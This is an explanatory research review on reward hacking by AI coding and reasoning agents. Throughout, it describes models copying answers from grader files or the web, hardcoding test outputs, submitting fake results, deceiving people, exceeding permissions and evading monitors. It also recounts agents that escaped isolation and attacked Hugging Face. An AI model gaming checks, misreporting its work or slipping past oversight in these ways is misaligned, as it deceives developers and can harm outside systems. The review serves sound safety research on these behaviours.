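On SWE-bench Verified, the clean pass rate was 36.49% without the monitor and 64.98% with it. The raw pass rate was lower with the monitor, at 65.68% compared with 77.84%, because passes that were not clean fell from 41.35% to 0.70%. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The training curves show that late in the unmonitored run, clean performance dropped sharply while the raw pass rate could stay high.

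The measure has a serious weakness because the monitor that decides which passes are clean also supplied the penalty in training. Any shortcut the monitor does not recognise would have escaped the penalty and would also count as clean. Training with a penalty favours such shortcuts, so we can conclude from the 0.70% that the known kinds almost disappeared, but very little about unknown ones.

The raw pass rate is a partial check because it does not depend on the monitor. If the model had replaced every known shortcut with an unknown one that worked equally well, its raw rate would have stayed near 78%. It fell to 66%, so the model lost at least some shortcuts without replacing them. The reviewer's search for new kinds of shortcut is also somewhat reassuring, although the reviewer is a model too and may miss the same ones as the monitor. A better check would be to compare both versions of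 the model on tasks with no internet access or project history.

Monitors can also cause harm when they are wrong. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) compared 20 RL runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on Python projects. Penalties from a monitor that judged the model's output either favoured deceptive explanations or punished valid solutions that the monitor had flagged by mistake. Repairing the faulty environment during training avoided both problems. These were short tasks with a small model, and the Qwen monitor examines an agent's actions, which are harder to disguise than its stated reasons. But a list of suspicious commands will also flag some legitimate ones, and the penalty then teaches the model to avoid a useful tool.

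### Looked-up solutions in other companies' models

Other models besides Qwen-Turbo also look up answers. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026), Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor did not know which attempts had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all attempts, it found the accepted change or the corrected file on the public web, and in 9% it searched the project's stored history.

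In a task about the program jq, an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent found a copy of the benchmark online, including the hidden tests and reference fixes.

Jain then replaced each project's history with a single version and blocked the internet except for a list of package sites. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The newer Claude model had gained much more from the loophole, but OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase.

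Jain works at Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant and trains its own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor also promotes a private benchmark, which looks better if public ones are unreliable. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and a company manipulating the results would be very unlikely to publish that.

The audit also helps interpret the Qwen figures. If 63% of Opus's 87.1 points came from looked-up fixes, that is about 55 points, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14. So the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of the looked-up tasks anyway, by working them out or remembering them. Something similar probably happened with Qwen-Turbo. On SWE-bench Verified, the unmonitored version had 41 points of hacked passes, and the monitored version had 28 more points of clean passes than the unmonitored one. Much of that 28-point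 gain may therefore come from the model no longer looking up answers it didn't need, rather than from better programming.

In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how well sealing prevents shortcuts. Three AI judges voted on whether three open models had tried a shortcut in each attempt, and their verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual.

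| Condition | Tried a shortcut | Shortcut succeeded | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions, internet on | 90.1% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| Usual instructions, internet off | 91.0% | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Told to work independently, internet on | 13.8% | 8.9% | 76.9% |
| Told to work independently, internet off | 13.2% | 8.7% | 79.0% |

Turning off the internet more than halved the number of successful shortcuts but didn't change how often models attempted them. Models fell back on files on the disk and on what they remembered from training, which an environment can't remove. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for the same reason, citing growing contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It suggested SWE-bench Pro instead, the benchmark on which Jain found the look-ups four months later.

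The instruction worked much better than the sealed environment. It told the model to construct its own solution and ruled out online sources, later versions, local caches and memorised fixes. Attempts at shortcuts fell by more than three-quarters in all three models, so these models could recognise the whole class of behaviour from a description. This gives some hope that a model can learn a general rule instead of a list of banned actions. But these were tests, where ignoring the instruction brought no reward. In training, a model that disobeyed and passed would get the full reward unless a monitor caught it.

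Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested searched for leaked answers even in an environment where no answer could leak. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception.

### What the tests leave out

A model can also pass by writing a bad fix that the tests don't catch. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) produced wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a set of training environments. Among tasks that people had rated as equally hard, AI systems scored about 14 points higher on the ones with weak tests. Wrong fixes may account for part of those higher scores, but the tasks with weak tests may also be easier in ways the ratings missed.

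A project's maintainers judge whether a fix is good enough to accept. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) whether they would accept each of 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

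Because reviewers disagree with one another, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of those, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore scored 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the benchmark's automated score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

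The maintainers' reasons for rejecting the patches ranged from poor style to changes that broke other code or did not fix the bug. Some of the rejected patches were false positives, incorrect fixes that passed the tests. Others had faults that tests don't check, such as clumsy code that ignores the project's conventions, so in training they earn the same reward as well-written fixes.

METR notes that the agents had one try and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked some of the automated tools they normally use. Better instructions might solve many of the style problems, and models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might do better. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this result was weak and depended on which models METR included. The evidence for a gap between the acceptance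 rate and the test score is much firmer, and that gap appeared in all three projects.

Even if the Qwen monitor had caught every looked-up answer, a bad repair could still have passed, because the monitor blocks some ways of passing the tests but doesn't make them more thorough.

### Small models that did not learn to hack

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is good evidence that RL on tests doesn't always end in reward hacking. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted to produce the behaviour in order to study it. It wrote about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately faulty grader. Some were trivial to exploit, such as a grader that passed any program containing a particular comment. Others took skill, such as one that let the submitted program change the inputs from which the grader then worked out the expected answers. Each problem also had a secure grader, so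 the researchers could count a hack whenever the two graders disagreed. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle deduce the fault.

EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the number of attempts, the mixture of exploits and other settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In the published run, the gap between the two graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from honest but buggy programs that the faulty grader accepted. The models learned hacks readily only when the prompt told them to look for hacks, which EleutherAI considered too unlike real training to be useful.

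Next the researchers trained four models directly on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen less than 5%. Qwen rarely hacked unless asked, which may be why RL had so little to reinforce.

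The graders accepted many bad programs ($A$ was large), but the models almost never found them while solving problems ($F$ was small). The exploits in the Qwen Team's own training were much easier to find, because coding agents routinely download files from GitHub. A more capable model would presumably find more of EleutherAI's exploits.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, got further with open models by giving them the knowledge they lacked. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems whose graders had three known faults. In one version, the prompt described the faults and asked the models not to exploit them. All four still learned to do so in most runs.

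In the other version, the prompt did not mention the faults. Instead, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described them. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. So a small model may fail to hack because it doesn't find the trick on its own, and reading about the trick can be enough to change that. This matters for larger models, whose training text may already contain many descriptions of real reward hacks.

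### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

The UK team was trying to reproduce a more worrying result from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The November 2025 study examined how learning to hack coding tasks affects a model's other behaviour. The Anthropic team told a model about the hacks in its prompt or through invented documents, the two methods the UK team later copied, and then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's real training.

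Rogero (2026) summarises the outcome in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for much stricter controls on AI. Once the model had learned to exploit a loophole in a test suite, it also deceived people, interfered with monitors and sabotaged safety research far more often in situations that had nothing to do with tests. The coding tasks did not directly reward any of this.

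The UK team's results were less uniform, since its models hacked consistently but the hacking did not consistently lead to other misbehaviour. The largest effect was in a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo runs did 65% of the time. Part of that run's misalignment score may have come from general drift, since a copy trained without any hacks available also got slightly worse. For the largest GPT-OSS model, misbehaviour rose only minimally in one version of the experiment and fell in a third version, which combined the prompt with the documents. Hacking does lead to other misbehaviour in some models, but nobody yet knows what determines how strong the effect is.

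In some runs, Golechha and colleagues also used a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model then more often submitted a hack after trying to solve the problem honestly in its written reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these hacks.

Anthropic tried the obvious remedy, further RL on human feedback. According to Rogero, this removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

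A second remedy worked better. Anthropic told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model then learned the hacks as a case of following instructions, which is usually thought to give it less reason to generalise from cheating to other kinds of wrongdoing. Rogero notes, however, that researchers understand the mechanism poorly and that the method has known gaps. The model also still scores by hacking, so developers still have to find the flaws in their tests.

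## Long tasks with tools and an exact score

Writing a compiler, or tracing a fault through server logs and then writing a script to fix it, takes an agent many more steps than repairing one bug. A program can still score such work exactly, by running the compiler on sample programs or recalculating the figures that the agent reports. But the extra steps give the agent more chances to depart from the intended method. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, and they often come with more files and more network access, so length, difficulty or access could each be what makes loopholes more common.

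Nearly all the public evidence comes from tests of finished models. A hack in a test shows that a model can find a loophole and will use it, but the test doesn't change the model. In training, a successful hack is rewarded, which makes the model more likely to hack again.

### Why a rare loophole matters more on a hard task

Suppose that an attempt at some task succeeds honestly with probability $s$ and through a loophole with probability $h$. The share of rewarded attempts that are hacks is

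$$\frac{h}{s+h}$$

If $s$ is 0.60 and $h$ is 0.04 (both invented values), the share of rewarded attempts that are hacks is 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. If $s$ falls to 0.02 on a harder task and $h$ stays the same, the share rises to 0.04/0.06, or about 67%. In 128 attempts, the easier task yields about 77 honest successes and the harder one about 3, with about 5 hacks on each.

Each hack can also have a larger effect on the update, because the formula given earlier for mathematics answers gives a success more weight when successes are rare. With the numbers above, a rewarded attempt gets a weight of 0.75 on the easier task and about 4 on the harder one. Each hack on the harder task therefore pushes the model about five times as hard, even if hacks are no more frequent there.

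Length alone can lower $s$. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 10-step task about 60% of the time and a 76-step task about 2% of the time. A loophole that skips most of the steps doesn't get harder to use as the task gets longer.

In practice $h$ changes too, and it can rise or fall. As with the train puzzles, a model that is stuck is more likely to try a shortcut, but only if it is capable enough to find one.

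### Chains of steps

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of technical work: building a data pipeline, finding a fault in server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. Agents worked on the steps of a task separately or in chains of up to seven, where each step needs the output of the one before. An agent had 15 minutes per task and could use a command line, Python and a folder of files, but not the internet. A grader the agent could not access recalculated the right result. A second program searched the log of the agent's actions for signs that it had used a loophole, so one attempt could count as both correct and a hack.

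In one of the log tasks, the agent had to pick out certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte file, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found an index file that belonged to the grader and wasn't mentioned in the instructions, and copied the correct answers from it in two calls. In a pipeline task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that the script looked only for three numbers and a model file. It then submitted invented numbers and an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

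Models that expose their reasoning gave an explicit rationale of this sort in 72% of their hacks.

The hack rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, then jumped at five and levelled off. The jump may not be due to length. Thaman points out that in all four kinds of task, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent can't see, such as a hidden part of the data. From that step on, the agent can no longer test its own work and has to hand in a result without knowing whether it is right.

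Thaman also built chains from much simpler tasks, such as checking a list of dates or comparing version numbers. At five steps, models hacked 2.3% of these chains on average, compared with 8.1% of the main chains of the same length, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

These figures include every loophole a model tried, even those the hidden check caught, so they are higher than the share that would have earned a reward in training. But the log search only detects the kinds of trick that Thaman wrote rules for, so it could miss others. A manual check of 50 flagged attempts found 3 mistakes, all borderline, and a check of 50 unflagged ones found none.

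### Large programs and small tests

Another measure of a task's length is the size of the program the agent has to write. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. Hidden tests combine these features without adding requirements beyond the specification. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test can require all three in a single query.

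The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

where $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of hidden ones. They ran agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. All came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely.

The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. The relationship is loose (R² = 0.21) because some small programs have awkward interactions and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

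Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways features can interact. This is plausible because a program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features, while one with 40 has 780. Testing each feature would take four times as many tests in the larger program, and testing every pair would take about 17 times as many.

Deliberate exploits were rare and did not cause most of the gap. More typically, an agent wrote separate code for each database feature, and each piece worked alone but could not use what the others produced. One such database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. In the most striking exploit, an agent using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had to write a C compiler. It worked out the expected output of every visible test program in advance and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and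 none of the hidden ones.

The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program, which generated versions and kept the best, chose the table. No model was being trained, but RL selects in much the same way. Given those two attempts and only the visible tests, it would have reinforced the table over the real compiler.

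Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models, as measured by their scores on the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, had smaller gaps. This is encouraging, but the gap reflects competence as well as honesty. A weak model that does its best to build a database but fails to connect the parts gets a large gap, while a program that fails every test, visible and hidden, gets a gap of zero. So the finding mostly means that stronger models wrote programs that worked better, which is a rise in $s$ in the terms used above. It is weaker evidence of how readily those models would take a loophole they noticed.

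Improving the visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Extra tests seem to help an agent that can do the work but lacks feedback, and to do little for one that can't do the work.

Human supervision does not remove the problem either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler with a person guiding it throughout, and the compiler passes a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On *SpecBench*, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The suite used during development contained only valid programs,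 so nothing penalised the compiler for accepting invalid ones.

An earlier study by the same group, printed as an appendix, varied the number of steps but kept the tasks the same. Agents had to speed up pieces of code that run on graphics chips. They could see how fast each piece ran by itself, but the real aim was to speed up the training of a whole model that used it. The visible measure improved but the real one did not in 26.4% of tasks after 10 steps and in 57.8% after 100 steps. The researchers suggest that agents made most of the genuine gains in the early steps and increasingly found tricks in later ones.

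They also asked the agent to review its history for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score jumped. This cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics code but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm puzzles. In this setting, more steps did mean more hacking, though partly because each extra step was another chance to pick a version by its visible score.

### Harder versions of the same work

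Thaman separated difficulty from length more cleanly. Each step has a standard version and a hard one, which has two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. A successful honest attempt took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. According to Thaman, both versions had the same loopholes, although the hard ones contain more decoy files, which may have led some models to use them.

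| Model | Tasks solved | Hack rate, standard | Hack rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
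| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked more on the hard versions. The two Claude 4.5 models, which had shown no hacking, began to hack occasionally. The sample is too small to say much about either of them alone, since zero observed hacks is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, but the increase across all the models is very unlikely to be chance. The models that hacked less had the largest proportional increases. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose more than sixfold, and o3's by about two-thirds.

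Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the tasks, but their standard hacking rates were 0% and 11.8%, so competence at the tasks does not explain which models hack.

METR, the organisation behind the maintainers' review of software fixes, has found the same tendency in the most capable models. It had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Some runs that seemed to succeed on tasks that take people many hours turned out to involve cheating. Rogero reports that METR's results resembled Thaman's, in that models that behaved well on standard tasks started to hack on harder ones.

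The highest rate came from an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI. Its tasks ask an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code, usually in another programming language, and some would take a person weeks. According to the risk report, as quoted by Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts on these tasks, often using elaborate methods to get at the grading material. That figure counts attempted hacks by one model on a draft of the benchmark, so it is a poor guide to long tasks in general. Hacking is tempting on these tasks because a complete answer, the original program, already exists somewhere.

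In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate how long a job a model can complete. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, the model used its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating, and METR did not consider it a robust measure.

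### Tasks with no honest way to full marks

In the hardest tasks, honest success is impossible, so $s$ is zero and every rewarded attempt is a hack. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes several such tasks in its set of eight. In two of them, the model gets a programming problem, one easy and one hard, with a test that expects a wrong output. In a data-entry task, one of the files the model needs is empty, and a script checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In a sales task, the confirmed sales don't reach the model's quota, and its emails mention invalid sales that it could log.

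The other four tasks have a looser link between behaviour and score. A customer service agent can share its rating link mainly with friendly customers, and an email assistant can hide a message recommending a rival product. In two multiple-choice tasks, the model learns that a wrong answer or a harmful action will score well. All of these tasks are short compared with *SpecBench*, and the researchers did not test long programming work.

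Every model hacked at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Average hacking rates were highest on the easy programming problems, the sales task and one of the multiple-choice tasks, although the order varied between models.

Easy programming problems produced more hacking than hard ones because an attempt counted as a hack only if it passed all the tests, including the wrong one. On a hard problem, the model first had to solve everything else, so difficulty lowered $h$. Thaman's hard versions lengthened the honest route but not the shortcut, and hacking increased.

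This also helps reconcile conflicting results about capability. Rogero lists ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. More capable models generally hacked more on it, though Claude models were an exception. *SpecBench* found that more capable models hacked less. Extra skill can only make the loophole easier to use when a task is impossible, but on a task like writing a database, it mainly makes an honest solution more likely to work.

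Models hack less when they are allowed to give up. In the data-entry task, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip any item they couldn't do, and the hack rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well on the programming problems. Forbidding the specific exploit nearly eliminated hacking in the sales task but again had less effect on the programming problems. The researchers note that developers would rarely know the exploit in advance and so couldn't write such a precise instruction.

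General instructions have a mixed record. In NVIDIA's tests on software repairs, described earlier, telling models to work independently cut attempted shortcuts by more than three-quarters. In a METR experiment from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, the hack rate on one task was 80% both with the original prompt and with an added request not to cheat. The rate was 95% with a request to use only methods that the designer likely intended, and 70% with two other wordings. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests a small number of attempts, so the differences may be noise. The experiment does show that a model can hack most of the time despite an explicit instruction against it.

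Higher reasoning effort had a small effect on hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied reasoning effort for six models. All six hacked more at high effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking.

### What the agent can reach

Access is the easiest of the three to change, and the results in Thaman's benchmark are good. The standard environment followed common practice by keeping the checking scripts and some of the grader's files in folders the agent could read. Thaman then tried four changes, separately and together.

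| Environment | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent did each step | 4.4% |
| Grader's extra files out of reach | 4.1% |
| Strict, protected grading outside the agent's environment | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the four changes cut the rate by 87.7%. They had little effect on the share of tasks solved, which was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance. If the changes had acted independently, multiplying their separate effects would give a rate of about 1.3%. The actual rate was slightly lower, perhaps because an agent that lost one shortcut sometimes had no other.

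This result measures how finished models behave when they first face the hardened environment. In training, a model would get many thousands of attempts at it and be rewarded whenever one of the remaining tricks worked. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtler exploits. Even a large cut in hacking leaves a problem on very hard tasks, where honest success is rare. If hardening reduced $h$ in the earlier example by 87.7%, from 0.04 to about 0.005, hacks would still make up about a fifth of the rewarded attempts when the honest success rate is 0.02.

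Thaman's agents also had no internet access. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched for the answer key online. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. Removing the browser would prevent this, but BrowseComp measures the ability to search the web, and many of the long tasks that companies care about need a connection for similar reasons.

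The most serious case so far combined very hard tasks, long runs and more access than anyone intended. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have no solution. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, and most were supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the unsolved 198. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 took part in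 the attack. Most had already obtained the right answers by a shortcut. But they had read the public version of the grader, which also checks whether an answer came by the intended route, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past that check. OpenAI's own copy of the grader did not include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI has since announced stricter isolation and monitoring. A stricter grader normally leaves less room for loopholes, but here the agents kept going after they had the answer because they believed the grader was stricter than it was.

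### Evidence from training

None of these tests directly shows what happens when long tasks are part of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used an indirect method, comparing models before and after RL in four pairs of open models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1. In every pair, the version with more RL hacked more, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The smallest increase was for an Olmo model whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of other RL-trained models.

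The increase averaged 301% on the three tasks that involve code or a command line and 43% on the other five. All the models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards, so they may have picked up hacks there that carried over to similar tests. They may also just have become more capable, since some earlier models struggled too much with the data-entry task to hack it. The researchers could not see the training runs, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

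Thaman's benchmark includes a similar pair, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. V3 was then trained mostly on examples, and R1-Zero by RL alone. V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar difference in all four kinds of task. This is strong evidence that something in the later training affects the hacking rate, but it doesn't isolate RL, because R1-Zero also lacked the other training that teaches a model to be helpful and follow instructions. The Claude 4.5 models, which had RL as one part of a broader training process, had the lowest rates in the benchmark.

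More direct evidence comes from OpenAI's investigation of the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident. In one run that contributed to the main model involved, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files or grading code and tested the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training or evaluation run, an agent asked to recreate a software package used a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface to get the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. MirrorCode sets the same kind of task, and copying the original is the obvious way to cheat on it.

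OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, according to Forlini, but some still get through as tasks become more complex and models more capable. The company thinks the reinforced probing may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July tests. That is plausible and fits the timing, but the run had no comparison model trained without the hacks.

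Rogero describes another experiment, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. They trained o3 on claims about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then tested it when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. If this result generalises, fixing the instructions would help less than fixing the score.

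In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers deliberately trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward, and was willing to take long series of harmful actions to succeed at a task. Where there was no clear grader, or no high reward for misbehaving, it appeared well aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. The environments were chosen for their flaws and are much worse than a company would knowingly use, so the results are closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

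## Medical and science answers scored against a rubric

Medical questions, like the mathematics ones, usually come without tools, so a model can't search for the grader's files. A judge scores the reply against a rubric, so any loophole has to be in the judge's scoring or in the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

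### How half an answer gets full marks

Their reward resembles the formula for the heat pump report, except that a reply also earns points for avoiding something undesirable:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides the criterion applies to the reply and 0 if not.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a mildly sprained ankle. One criterion, worth 5 points, requires the reply to recommend rest and explain why heat is a bad idea in the first two days. Another, worth 3 points, requires it to say when to see a doctor. A third subtracts 2 points if the reply recommends antibiotics. The model's reply recommends rest and says when to see a doctor but mentions neither heat nor antibiotics.

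Under the judge's instructions, a criterion with several parts counts only if the reply meets all of them, so the correct score is (0 + 3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5. A careless judge gives full credit for the half that the reply includes, and the score becomes (5 + 3 + 2) / 10, or 1. A reply that also explained the point about heat would get the same score of 1, so training would not teach the model to include it.

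### One model, two judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that software generated from reference answers. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings identical.

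A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked replies to 300 held-out questions per subject every 25 training steps. The panel had no influence on training. It used the same rubrics as the judges, so any difference in the scores came from the marking.

To see what training was teaching, the researchers looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

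$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the credit for criterion $k$ is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. If the ankle reply gains credit for both positive criteria between two checkpoints, and the panel rejects only the credit for the 5-point criterion, the rate is 5/8, or 63%.

| Subject | Judge in training | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
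|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting levels are weak evidence of what the models learned. Before any training, the weak judge gave wrong credit on about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, and the model met few criteria honestly, so a large share of its credits were mistakes. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence, but it may not require any new trick. Once the model meets the criteria it can satisfy honestly, most further credits will be mistakes.

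The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's score for the medical replies rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps and then gradually fell to 0.36.

HealthBench, a public benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, shows a similar turning point. The model started at 0.214. Under the weak judge, it reached 0.293 at step 200 but fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end. By this measure, the loopholes reduced the model's improvement under the weak judge but did not erase it.

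When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

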